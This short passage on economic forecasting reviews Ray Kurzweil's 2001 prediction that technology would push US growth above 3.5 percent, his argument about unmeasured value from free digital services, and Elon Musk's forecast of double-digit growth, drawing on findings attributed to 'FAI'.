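The few older forecasts that better computers would speed up growth have done badly. In a January 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil expected accelerating technology to push American growth above 3.5 percent a year. Computers improved enormously between 2002 and 2024, but FAI finds that growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

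Kurzweil's explanation is that official figures miss the value of free digital services. He cites a survey suggesting that by 2019 social media alone gave Americans benefits worth more than $1 trillion a year, which would be about a twentieth of US output. Spread over the previous 15 years, that would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, too little to make his forecast correct.

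Elon Musk goes further, predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. FAI quoted the prediction in January 2026, so its first deadline passes by the middle of 2027.
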